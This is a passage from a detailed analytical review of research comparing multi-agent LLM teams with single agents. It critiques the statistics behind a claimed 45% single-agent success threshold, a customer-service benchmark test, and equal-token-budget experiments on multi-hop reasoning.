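Error counts by type are better evidence that an orchestrator can catch problems. Agents failed to use information established earlier at rates of 15.8% to 25.2% in the baseline and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Coordination failures were most common in hybrids, at 12.4%, compared with 1.8% in orchestrator teams. Despite these lower error rates, teams with an orchestrator succeeded about as often overall as single agents, at 46.3% and 46.6% respectively.

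### The regression, term by term

The formula for choosing an arrangement is a linear regression that predicts a configuration's success rate from 19 terms and a constant of 0.430. Kim and colleagues rescale each measure to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient of 0.1 for a measure therefore means that a rise of one standard deviation in that measure goes with a success rate 10 percentage points higher, other things equal. A term with a multiplication sign shows how the effect of one measure changes with another.

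The p-value is the chance of seeing an estimate at least this far from zero if the true effect were zero. The last column contains p-values that account for dependence between results on the same benchmark. The paper gives these for six terms.

| Term | Coefficient | p | p, grouped by benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model capability | 0.126 | 0.008 | 0.059 |
| Capability squared | 0.000 | 0.977 | |
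| Number of tools (log) | 0.166 | <0.001 | 0.172 |
| Number of agents (log) | 0.040 | 0.487 | |
| Single-agent success rate | 0.250 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Overhead (log) | 0.011 | 0.611 | |
| Messages per turn | −0.013 | 0.585 | |
| Redundancy, or similarity of agents' outputs | 0.006 | 0.780 | |
| Efficiency, or success divided by relative turns | −0.011 | 0.733 | |
| Error amplification (log) | 0.014 | 0.658 | |
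| Single-agent success × agents | −0.236 | 0.004 | 0.105 |
| Efficiency × tools | −0.096 | 0.002 | 0.205 |
| Overhead × tools | −0.033 | 0.211 | |
| Error amplification × tools | 0.022 | 0.332 | |
| Redundancy × agents | 0.024 | 0.034 | |
| Capability × efficiency | −0.011 | 0.653 | |
| Error amplification × single-agent success | −0.080 | 0.022 | 0.030 |
| Messages per turn × capability | −0.016 | 0.457 | |
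| Capability × tools | −0.051 | 0.112 | |

As expected, stronger models do better, and tasks that are easy for a single agent are easier for every arrangement. The squared term gives no sign that the benefit of stronger models speeds up or slows down. More tools also go with higher success. But there are only six benchmarks, each with its own number of tools, so the tools term may just reflect that WorkBench has 16 tools and fairly easy tasks. None of the five coordination measures has a clear effect on its own.

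The coefficient on the efficiency and tools term is negative, so as the number of tools rises, higher efficiency goes with lower predicted success. Single agents are the most efficient arrangement, so this term counts against them on tasks with many tools. This suggests the opposite of the paper's practical lesson, which is that teams suffer more from their inefficiency as a task needs more tools. The benchmark results don't support that lesson either. Debating peers beat single agents on WorkBench, which has the most tools, while orchestrator teams lost 6.6 points on Terminal-Bench, which has the fewest.

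The term for overhead and tools has the expected sign but is weak. Its coefficient was −0.162 (p < 0.001) on the original four benchmarks, but with six it is −0.033 and no longer significant. The paper also cites a 21% success rate for hybrid teams on WorkBench as evidence that they collapse when there are many tools, although its main results imply a rate of about 62%.

A more basic problem is that each coordination measure has one fixed value per arrangement. According to the paper, every hybrid configuration has an overhead of 515%, for example, whatever the model or benchmark. The regression estimates separate effects for six such measures (number of agents, overhead, messages, redundancy, efficiency and error amplification), but five arrangements allow only four independent comparisons. With fixed values, the six effects can't be separated, because many different sets of coefficients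 would fit equally well. Either the regression used more detailed values than the paper describes, or these individual coefficients mean very little.

Two of the predictors also depend partly on the outcome they are used to predict. One is efficiency, which is calculated from the arrangement's own success rate. The other is the single-agent success rate. In the single-agent configurations, which are a fifth of the total, this rate is either the outcome itself or an average that includes it.

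The extra terms add little predictive power. Kim and colleagues compare four versions of the regression using cross-validation, which fits each one to part of the data and tests it on the rest. The AIC also measures fit but penalizes extra parameters, and lower values are better.

| Terms included | Parameters | Cross-validated R² | AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, tools and agents | 4 | 0.360 | −238.8 |
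| Plus coordination measures | 10 | 0.363 | −243.2 |
| Plus single-agent success rate | 11 | 0.358 | −242.0 |
| Plus interactions (full formula) | 20 | 0.373 | −236.3 |

The full formula has the worst AIC of the four versions, although the paper reports it as the best. Its R² is 0.013 higher than the simplest version's, a difference much smaller than the standard deviation of R² between test rounds, 0.170. Adding the single-agent success rate, the supposed key to when teams help, slightly lowered R². Replacing the general capability index with each model's average single-agent score on these six benchmarks raises the full formula's R² more, to 0.413.

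The earlier four-benchmark version had an R² of 0.513. A drop to 0.373 after adding only two benchmarks suggests that the relationships don't transfer well to new kinds of task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that success rates are still difficult to predict on benchmarks that weren't used to fit the regression.

### Where the 45% comes from

The threshold comes from two coefficients. Let A be the logarithm of the number of agents and B the single-agent success rate, both measured in standard deviations from their averages. The part of the formula that matters is

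success = … + 0.040 A − 0.236 A × B + …

Raising A by one standard deviation changes the predicted success rate by 0.040 − 0.236 B. On a task where single agents do one standard deviation better than average, B is 1 and adding agents lowers success by 19.6 points. Where they do one standard deviation worse, B is −1 and adding agents raises it by 27.6 points. The effect is zero when

B = 0.040 / 0.236 ≈ 0.17

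A single-agent success rate 0.17 standard deviations above average works out at about 45%.

The first of these coefficients, for the number of agents, is very uncertain. Its estimate is 0.040, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155. If single-agent success rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the threshold ranges from about 35% to about 55% across that interval, even with the other coefficient held fixed.

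If the true value were zero, the threshold would equal the average single-agent success rate in the study, which is also about 45%. The threshold may therefore depend as much on which benchmarks and models the study included as on how teams work. A study of harder tasks could well produce a lower threshold.

The second coefficient, −0.236, makes the predicted benefit of teams shrink as single agents improve. It loses significance when the analysis groups results by benchmark (p = 0.105) or corrects for testing 19 terms at once (p = 0.084). Kim and colleagues nevertheless call capability saturation their most robust finding, because the single-agent success rate remains significant in both checks. But the coefficient for that rate is positive, which shows only that tasks that are easy for single agents tend to be easy for teams, not that teams stop helping.

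The calculation also assumes that adding agents changes nothing else, but going from one agent to a team raises overhead and lowers efficiency, and the formula includes both.

The best evidence for the rule comes from a simpler test of eight models on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Kim and colleagues checked whether the best team beat the single agent when the single agent scored below 45%, and did not when it scored 45% or more. The rule held in 15 of the 16 cases. The exception was GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, where a single agent scored 65% and debating peers scored 70%.

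This is less decisive than it sounds. With 20 tasks per case, each task is worth 5 points, and a typical score has a margin of error of about 20 points. In five of the 15 correct cases, the best team and the single agent differed by only one task. Comparing the single agent with the best of four teams also favors teams, because one of the four is likely to score well by chance. If the test uses only teams with an orchestrator, the rule is right in 12 cases, wrong in two and tied in two. On Terminal-Bench, six models scored below 45% as single agents. Adding an orchestrator and workers helped two of them, made no difference to two and hurt two.

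Chance can also create this pattern, because an unlucky single-agent score makes the agent look weak and the team's gain look larger. In *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, an independent test on customer service tasks, teams did no better than single agents even where the rule predicted a gain.

Still, the 16 cases clearly show that teams generally helped weak single agents more than strong ones. The two largest gains went to the weakest single agents on SWE-bench Verified: GPT-5 nano rose from 5% to 35%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from 15% to 40%. No model that started at 45% or more gained more than one task. It is reasonable to expect little from a team when a single agent already does well, but there is no good reason to treat 45% as an exact cutoff.

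### How far the 87% prediction goes

Kim and colleagues report that the formula picks the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out cases, compared with 20% for random guessing and 54% for a version that uses only the model's capability. It can do this with an R² of 0.373 because choosing an arrangement is easier than predicting a success rate. The formula can be wrong about how hard a benchmark is and still rank the arrangements correctly.

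According to the January 2026 summary, the formula works for 87% of "unseen task configurations." These configurations come from benchmarks that were also used to fit the formula, so it may have been fitted to results for GPT-5 mini on PlanCraft before being tested on GPT-5 on PlanCraft. That test is easy, because every team did much worse than a single agent on PlanCraft. A more useful comparison than random guessing would be to pick whichever arrangement did best on the same benchmark with other models. If that also came close to 87%, the formula would add very little.

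Kim and colleagues also tried the formula on three newer models, using BrowseComp-Plus. All three have the same score on the capability index, so the formula makes the same predictions for each.

| Arrangement | Predicted | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 52.1% | 45% | 36% | 34% |
| Independent agents | 41.3% | 35% | 40% | 36% |
| Orchestrator with workers | 48.0% | 48% | 44% | 48% |
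| Debating peers | 49.6% | 48% | 50% | 40% |
| Hybrid | 56.0% | 39% | 44% | 40% |

The average error was 7.7 points, which is decent for models outside the range of the original data. But all three times, the formula wrongly predicted that hybrids would do best. It also predicted that a single agent would beat both an orchestrator team and debating peers, but the single agent lost all six of those comparisons. A small trial would have been a better way to choose an arrangement for these models.

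The 45% rule fit these results better. The single agents scored 45%, 36% and 34%, and the best teams gained 3, 14 and 14 points over them, so the gain was smallest for the model at the threshold. These gains again come from picking the best of four teams after seeing the results.

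## A test of the 45% rule in customer service

Kim and colleagues derived the 45% rule from benchmarks in which agents don't interact with users. Many commercial agents deal with customers, who leave out details, change their minds or ask for things that company policy forbids. Ethan Yang and Xiangcheng Shi tested the rule in that setting in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*. They registered their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance and kept a public log of later changes. Teams of agents did worse than single agents in nearly every case, including where the rule predicts a gain, but the team design put them at a serious disadvantage.

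### The customer, the single agent and the team

The test uses *τ²-Bench* (2025), a customer service benchmark with airline, retail and telecom tasks. The agent must follow a written policy and has tools for reading and changing the company's records. At each turn it can send the customer a message or call a tool, but not both. A second language model plays the customer. In telecom tasks the customer also has tools, which act on the customer's own device, so the agent has to explain to the customer how to do part of the work. The score depends mainly on the state of the records or the device when the conversation ends.

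Yang and Shi used six models from OpenAI, Google and the Qwen family. Each system attempted 50 tasks per domain three times, and the study, including follow-up experiments, covers about 7,950 conversations. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played the customer in most of them. The single agent is the benchmark's standard agent, which scored 80.7% on airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, close to the 82.5% on the public leaderboard.

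The team has three agents that run on the same model. The orchestrator makes the plans and is the only one that talks to the customer. The database agent is the only one that can use the company's tools. It can make up to four calls in a row to look something up, but only one call for each change the orchestrator orders. The policy advisor answers the orchestrator's questions and quotes the relevant lines of the policy.

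Suppose a customer wants to cancel a flight. A single agent looks up the booking, checks it against the policy and cancels it. In the team, the orchestrator writes a plan and may consult the advisor. The database agent then looks up the booking and reports back, and the orchestrator plans again before it orders the cancellation. The team makes at least two model calls for each turn with a tool call, while the single agent makes one.

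Yang and Shi chose an orchestrator because the other arrangements were poorly suited to a conversation. Independent agents, for example, would each need a separate conversation with the customer.

### One token ledger for the whole team

In a pilot, the single agent read 57 tokens for every token it wrote, so matching total tokens would mostly have penalized the team for sending similar prompts to several agents. Yang and Shi instead limited completion tokens, the ones the agents write. All three agents share one budget, which resets with each conversation.

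The limit depends on how much the single agent writes. For each model and domain, the single agent first completes its 150 conversations with no limit. The 75th percentile of its completion tokens becomes the base amount, and the team may spend four times that:

team's ceiling = 4 × (75th percentile of the single agent's completion tokens)

With GPT-5 mini on airline tasks, the single agent averaged 20,808 tokens per conversation. The base amount was the 75th percentile, 27,477 tokens, and the ceiling was four times that, or 109,908. Yang and Shi chose four because it was the smallest whole-number multiple that would not have cut off any of the single agent's conversations in the calibration runs. The longest of those conversations used 3.85 times the base amount.

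No single call can write more than the base amount. When the ledger runs low, the orchestrator gets a notice to wrap up, and the team can no longer use tools. When less remains than a typical single-agent call needs, the conversation ends and the benchmark scores it as it stands.

The ceiling is fairly generous. The teams' median spending was 2.8 to 6.1 times that of the single agents. Under the rule *PACE* proposes for unequal budgets, a team's loss is good evidence against the team if it spent more.

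### Losses in 12 of 13 cases

Each case is one model in one domain. Yang and Shi ran 16 of the 18 possible cases as planned, and 13 passed mechanical checks for problems such as cut-off calls and garbled messages to customers. The three that failed, all with Qwen3.5 9B, also showed losses. The table gives the 13 valid cases. "Ran out" is the share of the team's conversations that exhausted the budget, and the last column compares median completion tokens.

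| Model and domain | Single agent | Team | Change in points | Ran out | Team's tokens (single agent = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 19.3% | −13.3 | 15% | 2.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 12.0% | −22.0 | 45% | 5.8 |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | +2.7 | 23% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5 nano, retail | 68.0% | 44.7% | −23.3 | 16% | 3.1 |
| GPT-5 mini, airline | 74.7% | 58.0% | −16.7 | 34% | 5.2 |
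| GPT-5 mini, retail | 76.0% | 48.0% | −28.0 | 43% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 mini, telecom | 77.3% | 66.0% | −11.3 | 18% | 4.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, retail | 77.3% | 41.3% | −36.0 | 58% | 5.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, airline | 78.7% | 62.7% | −16.0 | 31% | 4.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, retail | 80.0% | 25.3% | −54.7 | 67% | 5.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, airline | 80.7% | 55.3% | −25.3 | 51% | 6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, telecom | 91.3% | 10.7% | −80.7 | 68% | 5.4 |
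| Qwen3.5 4B, telecom | 94.7% | 23.3% | −71.3 | 63% | 5.3 |

The team did worse in 12 cases, each time by a margin too large to be due to chance. In the remaining case it gained 2.7 points, which is effectively a tie. Over the 12 cases in the main analysis, the weighted mean loss was 28 points (95% confidence interval 12 to 44).

The single agent scored clearly below 45% only in the first two rows, so those are the only cases where the rule predicts that a team will do better. In both, the team did worse, by 13 and 22 points. The rule was right in all ten cases clearly above 45%, but always using a single agent would have been right in those ten and in the first two.

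Yang and Shi also removed the ceiling in the three cases at or below 45%. With Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on telecom tasks, the team then matched the single agent's score, but its median token use was 5.5 times the single agent's. With GPT-5 nano, the team still scored 10 points below the single agent on telecom tasks and tied with it on airline tasks.

### Exhausted budgets and inaction

The next table sorts the 1,950 conversations that each kind of system had in the 13 valid cases.

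| Outcome | Single agents | Teams |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 1,362 | 768 |
| Made a wrong change to the records | 55 | 43 |
| Failed after running out of tokens | 0 | 666 |
| Made no change when the task needed one | 126 | 268 |
| Failed in some other way | 407 | 205 |

A policy advisor and a separate database agent should help to prevent wrong changes, such as a refund that the policy forbids. The drop from 55 to 43 is small enough to be chance. Single agents also made wrong changes in only 2.8% of conversations, so even a team that turned all of these into successes would have gained less than three percentage points.

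Averaged over the 13 cases, the teams lost 30.5 points, 22.4 of them in conversations that ran out of tokens. With Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, two-thirds of the team's conversations ran out of tokens, and none of those succeeded. Teams also failed more than twice as often by making no change when one was needed.

GPT-5 nano's teams failed differently, with 73% of their losses on retail and telecom tasks coming from conversations that finished within the budget. On telecom tasks, the team transferred 120 customers to a human, while the single agent transferred 79.

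Yang and Shi raised the limit on consecutive lookups from four to 25 in two telecom cases, and the losses barely changed, so the limit was not the main problem. They conclude that the extra cost comes from the orchestrator's planning.

To find out whether planning itself caused the problem, they built a single agent that drafts and reviews each action much as the team does, but in one context. It had the same token limit as the team.

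| Model and domain | Standard single agent | Planning single agent | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, telecom | 34.0% | 36.0% | 12.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, telecom | 32.7% | 27.3% | 19.3% |
| GPT-5 nano, airline | 42.7% | 45.3% | 45.3% |

The planning agent used about five times as many tokens as the standard one, with no detectable benefit. But it beat the team in both telecom cases, so planning alone doesn't explain the team's losses there. Either dividing the work or some other fault in the team's design caused those losses.

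Customer service is poorly suited to being split among agents in any case. The customer supplies information a little at a time, so the orchestrator can't divide up the job at the start, the way it could with the finance questions in Kim and colleagues' study.

### An orchestrator that could not see the tools

Another fault in the team was that only the database agent received the tool definitions, which list each tool's name and the information it requires, so the orchestrator had to request changes without knowing which tools existed.

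Yang and Shi had planned to accept the team only if the database agent carried out at least 90% of these orders exactly as issued. It did so for 25% of 2,744 orders. Another 13% named a tool that did not exist, and 19% used the wrong names for a tool's inputs. The system corrected both kinds of mistake. The database agent refused or diverted 41% of the orders and reported back to the orchestrator.

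The registered plan called for a fix and a rerun. Yang and Shi built the fix, which shows the orchestrator the tools' definitions but doesn't let it call them. In a trial on 15 tasks, the share of orders carried out as issued rose to 72%, or 13 of 18. They did not rerun the main experiment, which they report as a deviation from the plan.

This weakens the study considerably. A refused order probably leads to another round of planning, which uses up the budget, and exhausted budgets account for most of the loss. The single agent and the planning agent could both see every tool, so neither comparison isolates the effect of dividing the work. A developer would normally give an orchestrator this information, so the 28-point loss is a poor estimate of what a well-built team would lose.

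The largest losses are the hardest to interpret because Yang and Shi removed the budget ceiling only where the single agent was weak. The team lost 81 points with Gemini 3 Flash on telecom tasks, and nobody knows how much of that a larger budget would have recovered.

### How chance can imitate the 45% rule

The 45% rule also implies that teams help less as single agents get stronger. Fitting a line to each team's gain against the single agent's score is a biased test of this, because the gain is the team's score minus that same single-agent score. An unlucky run by the single agent lowers its score and raises the team's measured gain, so chance alone can make the line slope downward.

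The invented example below has four cases, and teams make no difference in any of them. The single agent's true success rate is 30% in two cases and 60% in the other two. Luck moves the single agent's measured score 10 points away from its true rate, while the team scores exactly that rate.

| True rate | Measured single agent | Team | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | −10 |
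| 60% | 50% | 60% | +10 |
| 60% | 70% | 60% | −10 |

The best-fitting line has a slope of −0.31 and crosses zero at 45%. Teams therefore seem to help below 45% and hurt above it, even though they have no effect in this example. The line crosses zero at 45% only because that is the average score in the example.

Yang and Shi prove the general result. If β is the true effect of capability on the gain, the fitted slope tends toward

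λβ − (1 − λ), where λ = (variance of true rates) / (variance of true rates + variance due to luck)

In the example, the true rates have a variance of 15², or 225, and luck adds 10², or 100. That makes λ about 0.69, so the slope is −0.31 even though β is zero.

The error shrinks as the number of tasks per case grows. Suppose true success rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 20 tasks per case, luck adds variation with a standard deviation of about 11 points and produces a false slope of −0.24. With 100 tasks, the false slope is only −0.06. The check in which the 45% rule held in 15 of 16 cases used 20 tasks per case, so the problem is serious there.

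The regression behind the rule predicts success rates rather than gains, but error in the measured baseline can also affect it. For a single agent, the measured baseline may be the same outcome that the regression predicts, in which case the two rise together one for one. In the example, the team's score rises only 0.69 points for each point of measured baseline. A regression on both single-agent and team scores would therefore show a smaller baseline effect when there are more agents, which is the pattern that produces the 45% threshold. The error is probably smaller here than in the 16-case check, since most of the data come from benchmarks with 50 or 100 tasks.

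Yang and Shi simulated a 16-case check with 20 tasks per case. When capability had no effect on the gain, the rule predicted the right direction 60% of the time on average. When the gain fell by 3 points for every 10 points of capability, the rule was right 74% of the time. A result as good as 15 out of 16 occurred in 1% of simulations without the effect and 4% of those with it. Luck alone is therefore an unlikely explanation for the original result, but the result is fairly weak evidence for a decline of that size.

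*PACE* tests for the threshold in data from four earlier studies. In Kim and colleagues' data on software and command-line tasks, teams with an orchestrator gained 5.6 points on average when the single agent scored below 45% and lost 13.9 when it scored higher. In the two largest sets of comparisons, the averages on either side of 45% differed by only about one point. Across all four studies, the relationship between team performance and the single agent's score did not detectably change at 45%.

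### Measuring capability on other tasks

To avoid the problem, Yang and Shi measured each model's capability on tasks that weren't used to calculate the gain. For GPT-5 nano on retail tasks, they averaged its single-agent scores on airline and telecom tasks, 42.7% and 32.7%, to get 37.7%. Luck on the retail tasks can't affect that average. Errors in the average don't create a false slope, though they can hide a real one.

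With this measure, the gain fell by 4.1 points for every 10-point rise in capability. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.1 points to a rise of 6.8, so the data can't show whether stronger models benefit less from teams. Yang and Shi had expected a more precise estimate, but results varied between cases far more than the choice of tasks could explain, and the main analysis had only 12 cases.

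The new measure also changes the question slightly. The 45% rule concerns an agent's success on the task at hand, and a general measure of capability can miss a weakness on that task. For example, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both score below 45% on telecom tasks, but their scores on the other two domains average 55% and 78%.

Another version of the analysis splits the repeated runs so that luck in the baseline no longer carries over into the gain. This version is closer to the rule as Kim and colleagues state it. The slope is similar: the gain from using a team falls by 4.4 points for every 10-point rise in the single-agent baseline, with an interval from a fall of 9.5 to a rise of 0.7. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that teams help less as single agents improve, as the rule claims.

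### The effect of simulated customers

The choice of simulated customer can also affect the comparison. Yang and Shi repeated three airline cases with GPT-4.1, the benchmark's default, as the customer. In the GPT-5 nano case, the single agent's score fell from 42.7% to 37.3%, and the team beat it by 10 points. This is the only clear gain for a team in the study, and it is in the direction the 45% rule predicts. The change in the gain may still be luck, since its confidence interval includes zero. In the two Gemini cases, the team's loss grew by only three or four points.

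Changing the model that plays the simulated customer can shift scores by similar amounts. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) changed only that model and kept the same agent, on retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

They also had people in several countries play the customer on 18 of the tasks. The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants. The rate was 50.6% with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The same agent can therefore fall above or below 45% depending on who its customers are.

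Simulated customers also tend to be easier to serve. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators on 165 τ-bench tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. People wrote short messages and held back details, while simulators tended to be polite and volunteer everything at once. Having all the details at once should, if anything, make a task easier to plan and divide, so teams might do worse with real customers than these tests suggest.

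The automatic scoring is another source of error. When the benchmark scored a conversation as a failure, participants judged it successful 70.6% of the time. They also judged a third of the benchmark's successes to be failures or only partial successes. These figures come from the older benchmark, but *τ²-Bench* also scores conversations largely by their final state.

A better test of the rule would need harder tasks, since Yang and Shi had only two cases clearly below 45%. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes a way to generate such tasks. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on a corrected version of τ²-bench in nearly every setup, but only 28% to 61% on new tasks in the same three domains. Scores in that range would put more cases on both sides of the threshold. The test would also be fairer to the team if the orchestrator could see its tools.

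## Single agents and teams given the same thinking tokens

In the customer service test, teams could spend several times as many completion tokens as single agents. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams the same limit on thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model writes while it reasons, excluding the prompt and the final answer. They argue from information theory that a single agent should do at least as well as a team under the same limit, and their experiments mostly support this.

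*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* models a team as a hierarchy of votes and works out when the vote is more accurate than the individual voters, and when it also beats a single agent with the same budget.

### What a summary can lose

Let Y be the correct answer to a question, C everything in a single agent's context, including its reasoning so far, and M a message written from C. The data processing inequality says that processing information can't add information about the answer:

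I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An agent that reads only the summary M therefore has at most as much information about Y as an agent that reads C. Its lowest achievable error rate is also at least as high, P(error | C) ≤ P(error | M), because an agent with C could write the summary itself and answer as the agent that reads only M would.

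The argument assumes, as Tran and Kiela state openly, that the single agent uses its whole context perfectly. An ideal reader of a 200-page file never does worse than an ideal reader of its one-page summary, but a language model may well overlook a fact on page 140 that a good summary would have included. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, similarly find that a short message beats the raw context only if the reader saves more than it loses through omitted details and misreadings.

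The inequality also doesn't account for the gains from thinking longer. A model can often improve its answer by thinking more about the same information, and exchanging messages is one way to do that. *PACE* therefore notes that the inequality doesn't predict which system will do better at equal tokens, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Five teams under one budget

Tran and Kiela tested Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro on questions from FRAMES and MuSiQue. Each question, such as where the director of a certain film went to school, requires several linked facts. From MuSiQue they took only the questions with four links. The prompts contained no documents and the agents had no tools, so the models answered from memory.

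The single agent gets the whole budget B for one call. The teams divide it.

| Design | What the agents do | Division of the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | A planner lists the steps, and one worker does each step after reading the earlier results | equal shares for the steps |
| Parallel subtasks | A planner lists independent subtasks, and workers do them at the same time | equal shares for the workers |
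| Parallel roles | Two solvers, a fact extractor and a skeptic all work on the full question | a quarter each |
| Debate | Two agents answer, then criticize each other's answers | equal shares for the roles |
| Ensemble | Several agents answer separately, and a judge picks one answer | equal shares for the workers |

In the first four designs, a final agent also combines the results. Tran and Kiela kept the number of tokens used for planning and combining close to zero where they could. To make a single agent think longer, they also tried prompting it to consider several interpretations of the question.

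The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models and two question sets.

| Budget | Single agent | Single, longer thinking | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 33.7% | 36.4% | 32.2% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 36.6% | 37.6% | 34.2% | 36.5% | 38.0% | 31.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 39.7% | 37.9% | 36.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
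| 2,000 | 42.1% | 42.0% | 38.9% | 38.3% | 39.8% | 40.3% | 37.2% |
| 5,000 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 38.6% | 39.6% | 41.7% | 42.0% | 41.1% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 42.4% | 38.7% | 39.9% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

The plain single agent has the highest average at every budget except the smallest. Its lead over the best team is 3.0 points at 1,000 tokens and 0.3 points at 10,000.

The budgets are ceilings, though, and single agents stopped well short of the larger ones. With a ceiling of 10,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Qwen used 1,462 thinking tokens as a single agent, 4,465 in a debate and 6,230 in an ensemble. The single agent scored 27.1%, compared with 24.4% for the debate and 24.5% for the ensemble. That is good evidence against those teams, since they used three to four times as many tokens. But it doesn't show how well a single agent would do with 10,000 tokens of reasoning, because no single agent reasoned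 for that long.

Tran and Kiela treat the Sequential design as the main comparison because it is the closest to a single agent. *PACE* classifies it as one agent thinking longer, not as a team. In the results *PACE* extracted from the study, teams trail single agents by an average of 0.7 points across all six budgets if Sequential is counted as a team, and lead by 0.2 points if it is excluded. That lead comes entirely from the 100-token budget.

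The results for individual questions are better evidence than the averages. At 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 265 of 1,175 questions correctly both as a single agent and as a Sequential team. Only the single agent was right on another 124, and only the team was right on another 72. A split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The study's confidence intervals are harder to trust, because some of its scores fall outside their own intervals. For example, one debate score is 45.8%, with an interval from 46.1% to 47.7%.

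In 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer. This is the kind of handoff loss the inequality describes. In the other 101, the team never wrote the correct answer down. Tran and Kiela found that the teams tended to consider more people and places than the single agent did and to drift away from the question. Considering more possibilities also helped in some of the 72 questions that only the team got right.

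### The smallest budget and Gemini's token counts

At 100 tokens, debate beat the single agent by 8 points. Tran and Kiela discount this result because neither system can reason usefully with so few tokens. Their detailed figures suggest another explanation, that Gemini exceeded the limit.

Gemini models can exceed the thinking budget they are given. With 100 tokens requested on FRAMES, Gemini 2.5 Pro's reported use was 84 tokens as a single agent and 317 in a debate. Accuracy was 36.8% for the single agent and 64.9% for the debate. At this budget, debate led by 13.8 points across the two Gemini models, but by only 2.2 points across Qwen and DeepSeek, whose average use never exceeded the limit.

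The reported token counts may also be wrong. When Tran and Kiela requested 10,000 thinking tokens from Gemini 2.5 Flash on MuSiQue, the API reported using 1,687, but the visible reasoning came to only about 359. They suspect that the API counts reasoning it doesn't show. If the visible text is just a summary, the larger number may be right. Outsiders can't check how many thinking tokens Gemini used, so the study matches requested budgets, not the tokens the models used.

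Qwen and DeepSeek are therefore the fairer test. At 1,000 tokens, their single agents averaged 34.2% and the best team design 30.5%, a slightly larger gap than across all four models. In another check, with no limit, the single agent beat the Sequential team on all five versions of Gemini tested, but by less than half a point on four of them.

### Corrupted reasoning

If the single agent's advantage depends on using its context well, damaging that context should reduce the advantage. Tran and Kiela tested this with Qwen on MuSiQue at 1,000 thinking tokens. They let the model reason, damaged the text of its reasoning but not the question, and had it answer from what was left.

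With no damage, the single agent scored 26.0% and the Sequential team 22.9%. When random tokens replaced 70% of the reasoning, the single agent fell to 20.0% and the team scored 22.5%. Masking 70% of the words also put the team ahead, by 1.1 points. Deleting 70% of the words or adding up to 30 irrelevant sentences did not put the team ahead.

The team's score hardly changed even when most of its reasoning was nonsense, probably because the damage affected each worker's private reasoning but not the message it then wrote for the next worker. The team therefore had clean notes at every step, while the single agent had none until its final answer. A single agent that wrote down interim conclusions might have been just as robust. The experiment shows that intermediate notes protect against this kind of damage, but it provides little evidence about long contexts, where the text is intact and the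 model fails to use it.

### When long contexts make handoffs worthwhile

Models often use long contexts badly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) cites a test in which 11 of 13 models fell below half their short-context score once the input reached 32,000 tokens. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026), four leading models running long searches gave up, or gave uncertain wrong answers, long before their context windows were full.

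How much a model's performance declines as its input grows depends on what counts as a failure. Anchan and Sen gave a 20-billion-parameter open model the same arithmetic problems after different amounts of irrelevant text. It got between 3.5% and 6.0% of them wrong at every length up to 63,000 tokens, with no clear trend. But the share of responses missing the required answer line rose from 0% to 25.5%, though the arithmetic in most of those responses was still correct.

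They turn this into a model with two costs. A single agent becomes less reliable as its context grows, which they call the attention tax. A team that starts a new agent every few steps avoids most of that cost, but it loses something each time one agent summarizes its work for the next, the handoff tax. If a new agent takes over after every step, and unreliability rises in a straight line with context length, the team wins once the number of steps L satisfies

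L > 2(h + λs) / (λk)

Here h is the penalty for a handoff, λ the rise in unreliability per token of context, s the length of the summary and k the number of tokens each step adds. If λ is zero, the team never outperforms the single agent, as Tran and Kiela conclude under their premise.

Anchan and Sen illustrate the formula with a ledger in which each transaction is one step. With their invented values of 400 new tokens per step, a 300-token summary, and about a 2% chance of failure from each handoff, the threshold is 21.5 steps. The table gives the chance, under their model, of completing the whole ledger without an error.

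| Steps | Single agent | New agent every step | New agent every five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 84% | 75% | 85% |
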